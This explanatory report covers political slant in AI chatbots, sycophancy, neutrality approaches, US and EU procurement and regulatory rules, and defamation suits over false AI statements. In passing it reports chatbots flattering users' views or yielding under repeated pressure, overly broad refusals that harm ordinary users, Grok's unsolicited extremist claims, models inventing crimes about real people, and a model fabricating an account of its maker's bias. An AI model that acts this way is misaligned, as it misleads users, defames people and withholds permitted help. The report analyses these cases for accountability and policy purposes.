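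Refusals by the large companies offer limited protection against a determined campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight Llama model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as a version of GPT-4o. A campaign could run such a system on its own computers, where no company can refuse its requests. Refusals still stop casual misuse, but when they are too broad, much of the harm falls on ordinary users.

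It often makes sense to refuse one part of a request and answer the rest. In early 2026, University of Copenhagen researchers asked chatbots to recommend Danish parties to invented voters whose views came from real candidates' answers to a questionnaire. The chatbots recommended three parties disproportionately often, and some models never made certain other parties, including the Conservatives, their first choice. This is a good reason for a chatbot not to tell people how to vote, but it doesn't justify withholding the parties' positions or the location of a polling station.

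### One answer for everyone, or one for each user

A service that adapts its answers can be more useful. A tenant in Berlin needs German rules, and a beginner needs simpler language than an economist. Fisher and colleagues extend this idea to political views. A model with "reflective neutrality" would adopt each user's own leaning, so that the developer would not impose a single leaning on everyone. The opposite approach, "uniform neutrality", requires

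*M*(*x* | *K*) ≈ *M*(*x* | *L*)

where *M*(*x* | *K*) is the system's answer to question *x* when it has information *K* about the user, and *L* is different information. Taken literally, this would also stop the Berlin tenant from getting Berlin's rules, so a developer has to specify which information may affect the answer.

The main danger of adapting answers to users' political views is flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) found that all the models it tested tended to supply information that fitted the user's stated beliefs, sometimes making their answers less factual. The effect was strong when users asked the models to support or challenge their views. When users only mentioned their opinion and asked for general information, the differences were not significant on six of ten topics.

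Pressure over several messages can also change an answer. In an example from *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), a user who supports decriminalising abortion asks for the model's opinion. The model first calls the topic complex, but by the fourth message it replies that "the evidence favors decriminalization". This could be flattery or a view the model already favoured. To tell which, a tester has to run the same conversation with a user who argues the opposite. Flattery can also favour one political side. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) found that models gave way more readily to left-leaning users than to right-leaning ones.

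User satisfaction is a poor safeguard against flattery. The Transmitter reports experiments in which people trusted flattering answers more, were more likely to return to the model, and often described it as "objective" or "fair" when it was only repeating their views. A company that trains a model on users' ratings could therefore reward flattery by mistake.

Personalised messages are not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues found this in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), and in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving the model information about the user added only 0.43 points to its persuasive effect. The greater risk is that adapted answers leave existing beliefs unchallenged and that groups using different chatbots come to accept different facts. But *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* warns that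 a single slant shared by all the popular chatbots could make a whole society's views more uniform.

A reasonable compromise is to adapt the language, level of detail and local information to the reader while keeping the evidence the same. A landlord and a tenant could then get different examples but the same findings about rent caps.

### Correction as a new point of control

An uncorrected model keeps whatever slant its training text and developer gave it. This is the best argument for outside correction, particularly when the original slant comes from a government. But the same tools can shift a model's answers in any direction.

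*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) used a simple setup to study biased fact-checking. It connected GPT-5.1 to a web search restricted to left-leaning or right-leaning news sites and added a system prompt telling the model to express the corresponding principles. A deployer would use the same components, an approved list of sources and a standing instruction, to make a chatbot more reliable. A user who saw links to real articles would have had difficulty telling whether the setup was meant to bias the answers or make them more reliable.

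Retraining has the same problem, since Rozado found that a small amount could move a model in either political direction. Hackenburg and colleagues found that post-training and prompting could increase a model's persuasiveness by more than a tenfold increase in computing power would. Whoever controls those later steps may therefore have more influence than whoever owns the largest model.

A language model can introduce a slant when it edits text, even when its instructions have no political aim. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), a Google model instructed to improve social media posts while preserving their meaning shifted their stance on every topic tested, making them more favourable to the position in question on all topics except atheism. Across models, the size of the shift correlated only moderately (0.41) with the opinions the models expressed when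 asked. A model that seems neutral in a questionnaire could therefore introduce a slant when it rewrites or corrects another model's answers.

Velez and colleagues' results suggest that this danger is limited, because hidden persuasion had little effect and blatant persuasion is easy to notice, as xAI found with Grok. But a correction layer changes the very answers that users ask for. One protection is to have one group write the correction and another test it, using matched questions from both sides before and after the change. Another is to let users turn the layer off and compare the answers.

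### Whether a neutral answer is possible

Fisher and colleagues argue that no neutral answer exists. If they are right, developers can't make these trade-offs easier by aiming for one. One of their reasons is that the ideal of neutrality depends on values such as tolerance and civility, which some political movements reject. Neutrality is also impossible to verify, because judging it by its consequences would require knowing how an answer affects politics, and judging it by intent would require knowing what the developer really wanted.

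The philosophical part of the argument is not conclusive. The paper acknowledges that people who already accept tolerance might still agree on rules that do not assume one way of life is better than another. The argument also does not rule out comparing answers by how slanted they are, since an answer that reports the main evidence for both sides is usually less slanted than one that hides half of it.

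The paper therefore proposes eight ways to approximate neutrality. A model can refuse, give related information without answering, present all reasonable views, or answer and add a label describing its bias. A developer can treat all users alike, match each user's leaning, or publish the system's overall biases, perhaps on something like a food label. Society can also rely on many models with different leanings.

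Fisher and colleagues tested which of these approaches models used. On 3,000 prompts asking for political opinions, GPT-4o presented several views 99.3% of the time. R1 took a side without labelling it in about 21% of its answers, and Llama 3.3 in about 8%. But GPT-4o classified the answers, including its own, and agreement in a small human check was only 75%. The test also did not measure how well each view was argued, so an answer that paired a strong case with a weak one would still count as presenting several views.

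There is less evidence on the other approaches. Research on warnings suggests that labelling a biased answer would help somewhat. Using many differing models does not guarantee balance, because the paper's condition for diversity is only that the variance of the models' answers exceeds a threshold. Suppose ten models have positions between −1 (left) and +1 (right). If nine are at −0.3 and one is at +1, the variance is 0.152. It is the same if five are at −0.39 and five at +0.39, although only the second group is balanced. Most users would also have to consult more than one model. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) favours chatbots with several personas as a remedy for "manufactured consensus", but acknowledges that researchers have barely studied their effects.

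### The rent question under different adjustments

Suppose a tenant asks whether the city should cap rents. As in the earlier example, most housing economists expect a cap to shrink the supply of flats, and evidence from other cities shows that existing tenants pay less. Each adjustment would produce a different answer:

| Adjustment | What the tenant gets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse political questions | A suggestion to consult the city's website | No information, which favours the present policy |
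| Give both sides equal space | One paragraph for the cap and one against | Wide agreement about supply looks like an even split |
| Follow expert opinion | The evidence on supply and advice against the cap | Experts' values look like findings |
| Match the user's interests | The case for secure, affordable tenancies | A landlord who asks learns different facts |
| State a perspective | Support for the cap, labelled as giving priority to existing tenants | The label only partly reduces the influence |
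| Answer from approved sources | A summary of the city's housing reports | Whoever approves the reports decides which effects appear |

Refusing to discuss rent policy gains very little, because the discussion harms nobody. A service would have more reason to refuse if a user asked for 500 letters to the council from invented tenants. It could decline to write those and still explain the policy or help the user write one letter in their own name.

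For the original question, the service could report both findings, name the studies and state how confident researchers are in each. It could then explain that the decision depends on how the city weighs existing tenants against people still looking for a flat, and leave that choice to the user. A landlord should get the same findings, even if the service adds different practical details.

This answer is longer than many users want, and it still depends on which studies the service retrieves. If a landlords' association maintained the approved list, the answer could be accurate in every sentence and still omit most of what tenants gain. The tenant could discover the omission only by seeing the list and finding out who chose it.

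## Who is accountable for what a model presents

Different organisations may control the model, the documents and the filter behind a chatbot's answer, and each can blame the others when the answer is false or one-sided. Laws, contracts and courts have begun to assign some of the responsibility, mostly for false statements about people and for products that governments buy.

### One chatbot and four parties

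Suppose a software firm offers a housing-advice chatbot. The firm downloads an open-weight model, connects it to documents that a landlords' association maintains, and adds a filter that removes abuse and threats from retrieved passages and answers. A tenant asks whether the city should cap rents and whether a particular local landlord is trustworthy. The chatbot replies that caps shrink the supply of flats, without mentioning that existing tenants pay less. It also falsely states that the landlord has been convicted of harassing tenants.

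| Party | What it can see | What it can change | What it could fairly answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Training text, raters' choices and its own tests | Future versions, but not copies already downloaded | Honest documentation, including restrictions it trained into the model |
| Firm (the deployer) | System prompt, filter, retrieved passages and answers, if it keeps records | All of these, and the choice of model | Testing the whole product and correcting reported errors |
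| Landlords' association | Which documents it accepted and rejected | The documents | Errors in them, and any selection rule it kept quiet about |
| Tenant | The answer and any citations | The wording of the question | Repeating the accusation in public |

The last column is a judgment about fairness, and the law does not always match it. The firm bears the most responsibility because it chose the parts and only it can test them together. But it can't inspect the model's training text, and the developer may not know that the firm exists.

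Open weights make accountability harder because the firm's downloaded copy keeps its faults until the firm replaces it, whereas a developer that hosts its own model can correct it for every customer at once. But they also help, because the firm can run its copy without the collection or the filter and see whether the fault remains.

### US federal purchasing rules

The US government has tried to control slant in language models through its purchasing. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for language models that federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids models that favour "ideological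 dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), as quoted in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

Developers also must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. A model with an openly conservative or progressive system prompt could therefore comply. The principle mostly targets hidden slant, although the only dogma the order names is one the administration opposes.

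*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) tells agencies how to apply the order. Vought, who directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued it as memo M-26-04 on December 11, 2025. The memo repeats the two principles but leaves out the reference to DEI. Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a card describing the model or system, user guides, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

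An agency that wants more assurance, for example about a chatbot for the public, can also ask for:

- system prompts, and the types of output that filters restrict
- the results and methods of bias tests, such as matched political prompts
- any training that took place outside the United States
- any change made to comply with another government's regulations
- controls that a vendor added to someone else's model, such as prompts, fine-tuning and filters

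Under the memo, agencies should avoid demanding a model's weights where feasible. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

If a federal agency considered buying the housing chatbot, the firm's answers to these questions would reveal its filter and system prompt. The question about other governments' rules would matter a great deal if the model were Chinese, since Chinese law requires developers to restrict political content. But the firm might not know the answer, because it only downloaded the model. Vought acknowledges that vendors further from the developer generally have less information.

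The examples of added controls also omit document collections. An agency could still ask about them, but one that asked only about the listed examples might learn about the filter without finding out about the landlords' association.

### What GSA dropped from its contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, wrote its own contract clause and revised it twice. The first version, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out in March and named DEI as an ideological dogma, as the law firm Fox Rothschild notes in *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). Under this version, the government could suspend a system until it was satisfied, and a contractor that lost its contract over the principles could owe the cost of removing the system.

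By June the draft no longer mentioned DEI, according to the law firm Venable (2026), but it still defined the principles at length. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* explains that the draft would now require contractors to ensure that a system followed the principles, where it had previously required only "commercial efforts to ensure" this.

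No contractor could honestly promise that a model is neutral, because a model's answers vary and experts disagree about what counts as neutral. A government suppliers' association, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, objected that contractors "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes this and other objections among more than 75 comments. Palantir, which offers other companies' models on its platform, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for models it doesn't control. Nvidia argued that the draft clause put duties on publishers of open models who might never receive government data.

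Both companies have a point, but if GSA had accepted both arguments in full, nobody would be accountable for the model's own slant. In the housing example, the developer would be exempt because it never dealt with the agency, and the firm because it didn't train the model. A sensible middle position is that the firm can't guarantee that the model is neutral but can test it before choosing it.

The final clause is close to that position. It took effect on October 19, 2026, as a deviation from GSA's usual regulations, ahead of formal rulemaking. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause drops the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" and most uses of the phrase "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and the model must acknowledge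 uncertainty. Contractors must also use "best efforts" to vet AI subcontractors. GSA limited contractors' liability for removal costs to 25% of the order.

GSA said the revisions were meant to clarify definitions, reduce duplicate burdens and make the terms commercially workable. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thought the revisions showed how unworkable the neutrality requirement was. GSA could not abandon the principles altogether because the executive order still binds it, and contractors must still supply related documentation and testing methods on request.

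The government kept the power to run automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses, and to suspend a model at any time. Contractors must report within seven calendar days any material change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers less truthful. The June draft had required at least 30 days' notice of planned material changes.

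Seven days is slow for this kind of fault, since the update that led Grok to praise Hitler in July 2025 was live for only 16 hours. A contractor must also discover that a change increased bias before reporting it, so one that rarely tests its product will have little to report.

Under the clause, contractors need not pass on its foreign-control requirements to the publishers of fully open models, which release their architecture, weights, code and data. This exception does not cover models that release only their weights. The distinction makes sense if the concern is hidden influence, because outsiders can search training data for state media only if the data is published.

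The Pentagon has kept closer to the original wording. On October 20, 2026, its purchasing office issued templates for selecting disclosure requirements, instructing vendors and writing contracts. According to Harper, the accompanying memo requires compliance with the White House directives but lets each part of the department adapt the language. A company could therefore meet one standard for a GSA contract and a more explicitly political one for a military contract.

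### Neutrality rules and political pressure

The first argument for the rules is that the government is paying. If an agency answers citizens' questions through a chatbot, it should know whether the answers are slanted and who wrote the instructions. Several kinds of test suggest that most models lean modestly left, and the government also serves people who don't. The rules can also make companies disclose system prompts, filter categories and bias tests that they would otherwise often keep to themselves.

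Even the vague phrase "unsolicited ideological content" has a reasonable use. Whatever the reader's politics, it would be a good description of Grok's claims about "white genocide" in reply to a question about a baseball player's salary.

But officials could also use it against answers they dislike. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that ideological content "could mean very different things to different people". If the housing chatbot mentions racial discrimination when a user asks why some areas have few rented flats, one administration might consider that relevant history and another ideology. A supplier that could lose its contract over that judgment has a reason to remove the passage in advance. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final clause still leaves officials some room to force a supplier to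 comply, though less than the earlier drafts did.

Hickok (2026) criticizes the OMB memo for almost the opposite reason, arguing that it lets vendors evaluate themselves and gives existing contracts too little scrutiny. Both criticisms can be true, because a rule can be vague enough for an official to abuse and still too weak to reveal slant that a vendor has not looked for.

The First Amendment restricts government control of speech, but the government has wide freedom to choose what it buys, and a specification for its own chatbot does not ban anyone else's. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), however, the Supreme Court held that the government could not require groups to adopt its view on prostitution as a condition of funding, because the condition reached beyond the programme being funded. By analogy, a requirement for the version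 of a model that an agency uses is much easier to defend than one that determines what a company offers to everybody.

A developer could write a separate system prompt for a government agency at little cost, but training a separate model is expensive. It might instead retrain the one model that serves all its customers to satisfy the government, and the public would get the altered version. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws on social media moderation, the Supreme Court's majority wrote that it was not the government's job to "un-bias" private expression. But the case was not about government purchasing, and it is unsettled how far a model's output counts as its developer's speech.

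The rules are much narrower than China's, which apply to every service offered to the public. Whether they amount to censorship depends on how officials use them. Asking for accuracy and documentation is not a restriction, but if an agency used a contract to make a company remove a lawful view from its public product, that would be a restriction made under government pressure.

The disclosure requirements seem considerably better than the neutrality requirement, because neutrality is undefined and a reader can't check compliance with it the way they can check a system prompt. If the government tests for ideology, it could publish its method and past questions but keep new questions secret so vendors can't train for them.

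### Duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act does not require an ordinary chatbot to be politically neutral. Most of its relevant duties concern documentation. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required developers of general-purpose models to document how they made a model, give information to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. For models released before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

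Developers of free and open-source models must still publish the summary, but they are exempt from the first two duties unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. For the housing chatbot, the summary might show that the model was trained on certain news sites, but not whether those sites made its answers about rent more favourable to landlords.

Under the Act, the firm would be the provider of the chatbot, but probably not of the underlying model, because adding documents and a filter does not change the model. A provider must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. The tenant would not learn about the landlords' association from that disclosure. The Act sets much stricter duties for high-risk uses, which include systems meant to influence how people vote, but general housing advice would probably not count as high-risk.

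The EU wrote the Digital Services Act mainly for services that carry other people's content. A platform that removes a user's post must give the user a reason. The largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also assess risks to free expression and public debate, undergo yearly independent audits, and give approved researchers access to data. Google Search is one of them, so these duties cover its AI-written summaries. X is another, and in January 2026 the European Commission began investigating how X had handled the risks of adding Grok.

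The housing chatbot is far too small to fall under the duties on large services. The duty to give reasons also fits chatbots badly, because it applies to content that users provide, and a filter that blocks the chatbot's answer doesn't remove anything the tenant posted.

These rules give officials fewer chances to favour a viewpoint than a neutrality requirement does. But they leave a large gap, because a small service could give slanted answers every day and still comply with both laws.

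### False statements in court

Defamation law can cover the false claim of a conviction in the housing example, but not the one-sided answer about rent caps, because that answer harms no particular person's reputation. Nearly all the court cases so far have concerned invented crimes or misconduct.

Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, has sued two companies. He sued Meta in April 2025 over answers from its AI that placed him at the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. They settled that August without a court deciding what counted as bias, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on ideological and political bias in its AI.

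In October 2025 he sued Google in Delaware for $15 million. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that the issues mostly concerned errors by Bard, an earlier chatbot, and that Google had addressed those errors in 2023. But the complaint lists 22 statements from August to October 2025, including accusations of sexual assault and a claim that he had shot a man in the leg. Google does not contend that they are true.

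On July 24, 2026, Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, so the case could proceed to discovery, in which the parties exchange evidence. The decision is a limited victory for Starbuck because on a motion to dismiss, Delaware courts ask only whether a claim could possibly succeed, and Google had agreed for the purposes of the motion that an AI output can be defamatory.

Starbuck is a public figure, so he must eventually prove "actual malice", meaning that the people responsible knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. He relies mainly on his complaints to Google and on output he received from its AI. He complained publicly on X, and Google's legal department received letters from him on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the 22 statements. The AI's output included claims that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose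 politics Google's executives disliked, and that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users.

Judge Adams called the theory of an engineered bias "sensational" but would not reject it before seeing evidence. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses it as a case in which a chatbot's output allegedly incriminated its maker. That output is very weak evidence, because models routinely produce made-up explanations of their own behaviour and normally have no access to a count of affected users. The letters are much stronger evidence if they identified the false claims and reached people who could correct them.

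In an earlier Georgia case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement, but the journalist did not believe it. The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, after discovery showed that users saw warnings about errors. Walters had also produced no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this answer would probably be false. Google cited the case, but Adams found it of little help because nobody had yet established which warnings Google's users saw, and because Starbuck alleged that he had told Google about the problem in advance.

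A third case also concerns warnings and complaints. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, accuses Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, of calling him a murderer serving a life sentence. One summary allegedly cited Wikipedia for the life sentence, although the Wikipedia article did not mention it. Keene says that he complained repeatedly from May 2025 and that Google privately apologised for an unknown error. A federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed in September 2026. Keene's amended complaint of October 14 adds statements that allegedly appeared as late as September 28. The court has not decided whether his allegations are true.

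In September 2025, a Frankfurt court rejected plastic surgeons' request for an order against Google because it found the disputed AI summary "ultimately not false" in context. According to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons' AI Overview lawsuit*, the judges still thought that a false summary could unlawfully obstruct a business.

A Munich court went further in 2026. It held Google directly responsible for summaries that wrongly linked two publishers to scams and issued a temporary injunction against the company (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2026). Google is contesting the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

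American companies have another possible defence in Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for content that someone else provides. Google did not use it in its motion against Starbuck. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* describes a theory about social media platforms, that as more of a platform's content becomes its own, Section 230 protects it less and the First Amendment protects it more. A company that calls a chatbot's answers its own protected speech would therefore find it harder to argue that someone else wrote them.

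In the housing example, the landlord is probably not a public figure, so in most US states he would have to prove only negligence, not actual malice. If the chatbot had copied the false conviction word for word from a document, the firm might try to rely on Section 230, and the landlord could sue whoever wrote the document. The firm would have a weaker defence if the model had invented the conviction. The landlord should first send the firm the exact answer and a correction, because a company that has received a specific complaint can no longer claim that it didn't know about the error.

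### Telling users why an answer is missing

The Oversight Board found that models refused more often to criticise repressive governments. It wants companies to publish the government requests that affect a model's output, at every stage from training to the finished service, and explain how they responded. It also wants users to receive a specific notice when a legal restriction, company policy or government pressure leads to a refusal or influences an answer. The notice would identify the restriction and the country. Developers would pass similar information to businesses that use their models.

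Social media provides a precedent. Meta, Google and X publish information about government requests, and in 2024 Meta began telling users when it had removed their posts because of one. The Board makes binding decisions about content on Meta's platforms, but its proposals for AI companies are only recommendations.

Notices would work well for filters, because the software can record which rule blocked an answer. If the housing chatbot's filter stopped a reply about threats from a landlord, the tenant could learn that a company rule was responsible and rephrase the question. A refusal that the model learned in training is harder to explain, since the developer may not know which documents or ratings caused it. An honest notice could only state that the model declined and that no filter was involved. The model should not write the explanation, because its account would be poor evidence, as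 its confession about Google is.

Neither proposal would have revealed what was wrong with the rent answer. No government had asked for the omission and the model did not refuse to answer, so the tenant would have received no notice. Governments that restrict speech may also forbid companies to disclose the requests they receive, and informal pressure, such as a phone call to an executive, often leaves no document to publish.

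### Audits that separate the parts

An independent audit can look for slant that nobody has reported. Testing only the finished chatbot would show that its answers are one-sided but not why. A better audit would switch the components on and off. Suppose the auditors ask 200 questions about rent policy and count the answers that leave out what existing tenants gain:

| Share of answers with the omission | Without the filter | With the filter |
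|---|---|---|
| Without the collection | 20% | 20% |
| With the collection | 30% | 70% |

The filter has no effect on its own, and the collection alone adds only 10 percentage points. Together they add 50, so 40 come from the combination. This could happen if the association's few studies of existing tenants discuss threats of eviction and the filter removes those passages as threatening. The association and the filter's supplier could each truthfully report that their part did little harm when tested alone.

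This is a good reason to hold the firm responsible for the combined product, even if it wrote none of the documents and did not build the filter. The firm would also learn from the audit that it could fix most of the problem by adjusting the filter, without replacing the model or the collection.

Such an audit requires access to each component, which is much easier to get with an open-weight model. The auditors must also decide which omissions matter. A housing economist and a tenants' group might write different checklists, so the auditors should publish theirs. A firm that chooses and pays its auditor may prefer a lenient one, but even a paid outsider is an improvement on the self-evaluation that Hickok criticises.

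### Change logs and source records

A change log records each new version of the model, system prompt, document collection and filter, with the date and the name of whoever approved it. If the false conviction first appeared the day after the association added a newspaper archive, the firm would know to check the archive first. The timing would not prove that the archive was the cause, so the firm should remove the archive and ask the question again several times. A log would also have shown xAI, though not necessarily the public, who changed Grok's prompt in May 2025.

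A source record lists the passages, with their versions, that the model received for an answer. It could help a great deal in tracing the false conviction. If a passage contains the claim, the association has a faulty document. If a passage describes another man with the same name, the model or the retrieval system confused the two. If no passage mentions a conviction, the model most likely invented it. A similar record for Keene's search could show whether Google's system had retrieved the Wikipedia article and what the article contained at the time. In Starbuck's case, server logs would be much better evidence of how many people saw the false claims than the AI's own figure.

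To find out why the tenant studies were missing, the firm would also need a list of the documents the association rejected, with its reasons. Publishing the association's name next to the answer would be an easy first step, since a tenant who saw it might look for a second opinion.

Keeping records of conversations creates a privacy risk because people who ask about housing may reveal debts, illnesses or their immigration status. The firm could store the passage numbers and software versions separately from the conversation and delete the conversation sooner. But a person who discovers a false accusation a year later would have less evidence and might have to rely on a screenshot.

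Companies also have a reason to keep poor records. A detailed log helps a firm correct errors, but it can also be evidence in court that the firm knew about an error and did nothing. Voluntary record-keeping may therefore be weakest where it would be most useful. Customers, including federal agencies, could address this by requiring records in their contracts.
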